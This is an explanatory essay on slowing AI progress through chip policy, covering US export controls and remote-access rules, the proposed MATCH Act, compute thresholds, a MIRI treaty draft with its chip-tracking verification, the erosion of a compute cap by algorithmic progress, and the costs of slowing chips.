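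Moore's law has lasted over 60 years, but Gwern argues that nobody has seriously tried to stop it. Governments have subsidised chip research for most of that time, and the main chip-making countries have avoided major wars. The record therefore shows that Moore's law does well with government support, but it is little evidence of how it would do under opposition.

The political obstacle to slowing chips is larger than the technical one, because the governments best placed to do it are those whose companies earn the most from chips. Milder measures, such as ending subsidies, would do little. Bloom and colleagues fitted a formula to Moore's law in which the growth rate is proportional to research effort. If ending subsidies cut that effort by a tenth, price-performance would at first grow by about 43 per cent a year instead of 49. If chips account for 15 per cent of AI progress, AI that was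 ten years away would be delayed by less than two months.

### Export controls in late 2026

The strongest measures now in force are American export controls meant to keep advanced chips from China and a few other countries. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, added rules on high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment, partly to limit certain countries' ability to make advanced chips themselves.

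Policy on finished chips has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the agency's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the controls on chips and added one on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but the government never enforced the framework. A year later, the agency's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy on exporting some chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200. Officials would judge each licence application separately instead of presuming that they should refuse it.

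The new policy limited shipments to China and Macau to half the number sold to American customers and required the chips to pass independent tests in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. China's government was also limiting imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Their combined computing capacity equals about 4 per cent of what all the world's AI chips had at the start of the year.

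Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict such rentals. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that exporters will also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand.

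The rule on renting applies to data centres that give companies from the restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. An H100 has about 989 × 16, or 15,800, units, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s.

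At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s could still do the 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates Kimi K2.5's training took in about seven and a half months. The rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to run frontier-sized projects or serve millions of users from abroad, but a developer willing to wait could train a model that was near the open-weight frontier in 2026 without exceeding the limit.

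The proposed MATCH Act would extend controls on chip-making equipment to most of the DUV machines that ASML can still sell to China, and to repairs and software updates for machines already there. Zhang (2026) explains in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the American government would have 150 days, with a possible 90 more, to persuade allies to adopt similar restrictions. If diplomacy failed and waiting would seriously harm national security, the American government would have to impose the restrictions on foreign manufacturers itself. The Dutch government opposes the bill. In early December 2026, Congress was considering attaching it to the annual defence bill.

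Export controls may have helped keep China's share of AI computing small. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent is in the United States. It also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, which would be about 105,000 H100-equivalents. But American companies might have bought most of the chips even without controls, because they have more money to spend.

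Export controls on chips also do little to slow AI worldwide. During a shortage, other customers will buy nearly every chip that Nvidia can't sell to China. Controls on chipmaking equipment reduce the world's supply of chips more, because they limit how many chips factories can make.

### Compute thresholds and treaty drafts

Laws so far use compute thresholds mainly to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

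Treaty proposals would turn the threshold into a ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) took some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A more detailed draft comes from four researchers at MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with these limits:

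| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the limit allows, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. The researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) assumes that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely result. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will find the limit hard to justify.

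The coalition would also find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains why inspectors should track chips rather than look for secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many small sites, whereas nearly all the chips come from a few factories. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras. They might also be able to check where future chips are by timing their replies to messages from servers around the world. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres per millisecond,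 so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could send the reply from somewhere else.

Inspectors could also limit how fast groups of chips exchange data with each other. Suppose a group of 128 chips runs a 200-billion-parameter model and each chip produces 250 tokens a second. At four bytes per token, the group sends out about 130 kilobytes a second. To take part in a larger training run, the group would have to share updates for every weight, which come to about 400 gigabytes a step at 16 bits each. At 130 kilobytes a second, one step would take over a month. Developers could compress the updates or share them less often, so inspectors would need to revisit the limit over time.

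A country would gain little time by pausing alone. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries might last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes it as a preliminary sketch of a solution that would address the main problem but be hard to pass.

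### How algorithms erode a compute limit

A fixed compute limit gets weaker as algorithms improve, because developers can build better models with the same number of operations. If algorithms become *a* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years:

**effective compute of the largest legal run = limit × *a*^*t***

To hold capability constant, governments would have to divide the limit by *a*^*t*. The next table starts from a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and uses three of the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress:

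| Algorithmic progress | Limit needed after 5 years | Limit needed after 10 years | Time until a legal run could match Grok 4 under the original limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× a year | 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²² FLOP | 14 years |
| 3× a year | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 5.7 years |
| 6× a year | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 3.5 years |

In the middle row, after five years a single H100 could do the forbidden amount of computation in four months, and after ten years it could do it in half a day. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they don't think governments should monitor those computers even if governments could.

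They therefore propose banning research that would make general AI more capable, both because progress is steady and because a single discovery can undo years of safety margin at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Entirely different kinds of AI might need much less compute than neural networks. The coalition would check compliance through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, and would let developers of medium-sized models use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

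Algorithmic progress might slow under a compute limit, because some methods help only in large training runs. The earlier estimate for very small developers was that they get only 37 per cent of the usual threefold yearly gain, measured in logarithms. If the same were true of developers under the limit, their algorithms would improve about 1.5-fold a year. It would then be about 15 years before a training run within the limit could match Grok 4, unless researchers found more methods that work well in small runs.

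Better chips make it cheaper to break a treaty limit measured in FLOP, though they don't raise the limit itself. Doing 10²⁴ FLOP in a year would take about 80 H100s, which would cost $2.5 million. After five years of chip progress at 49 per cent a year, the same computing speed would cost about $340,000. Threefold algorithmic progress each year over the same period would cut the cost of reaching the same capability to about $10,000, even if chips didn't improve. Halting chip progress would therefore protect the treaty much less than halting algorithmic progress.

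### Limiting how many chips exist or how good they are

The MIRI treaty and chip export controls limit where chips go and how people use them. Governments could also limit how many chips factories make, or how fast chip technology improves.

Limiting the quantity of chips would at first slow growth more than freezing chip technology. AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, with better price-performance contributing a factor of about 1.5 and higher spending a factor of 2.2. Freezing chip technology today would still leave capacity growing about 2.2-fold a year as long as spending kept rising at that rate. When spending levels off, better chips will account for most of the remaining growth, so a freeze on technology will have a larger effect.

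A limit on quantity is also easier to check, since inspectors can watch a few large factories. They would have to measure computing power and not just count chips, because at Rahman's rate of 36 per cent a year, chips become 4.7 times as fast in five years. Research is harder to monitor, though a new manufacturing process can't have much effect until someone builds a factory to use it.

A limit on the number of chips also slows improvements in chip technology, because factories that make fewer chips gain less experience and earn less money for research. But when governments lift a limit on quantity, chip makers may have several years of unused designs ready to produce, whereas after a limit on technology is lifted, engineers still have to do the research.

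Scher and colleagues considered going further and dismantling both existing AI chips and the industry that makes them. A country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to build the necessary hardware, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. Scher and colleagues rejected this option because it would also end the safe uses of existing AI. Their plan leaves the chips in place, so a country that breaks the agreement could move much faster.

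### What slowing chips would cost

Slower chips would hold back science and medicine, partly by delaying AI that could help cure diseases. In the earlier example, faster chips brought AI forward by 1.3 years and added 60 million expected deaths. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 81 million people would die from all causes in 1.3 years. If AI had an 80 per cent chance of being safe and, as an extreme assumption, safe AI immediately ended all deaths, getting it sooner would save about 65 million people alive today, slightly more than the 60 million expected deaths. If safe AI prevented only half of all deaths at first, slowing chips would save more lives. Both results depend on the assumed 20 per cent risk from AI.

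A training limit would do less harm to medicine than slower chips would. AlphaFold 2, a later version of the protein-shape system, took roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about a third of the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval. Scher and colleagues would also exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Slower transistor progress would affect phones, hospital scanners and weather forecasts as well as AI, though slowing only AI accelerators would spare many of those uses. Gwern adds that a limit on chip progress would work like a minimum price for computation, which would hurt poor countries most.

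Limits on equipment can affect products that have little to do with AI. According to the Hindustan Times article, China uses DUV machines to make about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. The MATCH Act would stop that production from growing and hold back supplies of older kinds of memory during a shortage.

Restrictions also give China a reason to build its own supply chain. Chinese companies' share of chip-making equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. ASML's chief financial officer argues that the MATCH Act would speed this up. He has an interest in saying so, but Chinese factories that can't buy from ASML will need another supplier. ASML's sales to China also help pay for its research, so losing them could slow chip progress in the West. Over time, a second supply chain could weaken any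 agreement among the present suppliers to slow chip progress. New restrictions can also make such an agreement harder to reach. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the latest American chip curbs among the things that could strain relations with China.

Treaties also carry political risks, because governments could misuse the power to track chips, inspect data centres and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this but think superintelligence in the hands of one company or government would be a greater threat to freedom.

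Some people worry that progress would rebound after a slowdown, as in a pause overhang. A limit on chips carries less of this risk than a pause in AI training, because it stops the hardware itself from building up. Gwern's essay describes one technology that didn't catch up after an interruption. In 2011, floods in Thailand shut factories central to about a quarter of the world's hard-drive production. The storage company Backblaze had been paying $0.04 a gigabyte, and the price took two years to return to that level. Its costs fell by 45 per cent in the two years before January 2011 but by only 26 per cent in the two years before January 2017. The floods may not be the main reason for the slower decline, because mergers had also reduced the industry to three manufacturers and customers were buying fewer desktop computers. AI chips would probably rebound more strongly if demand for them stayed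 high.
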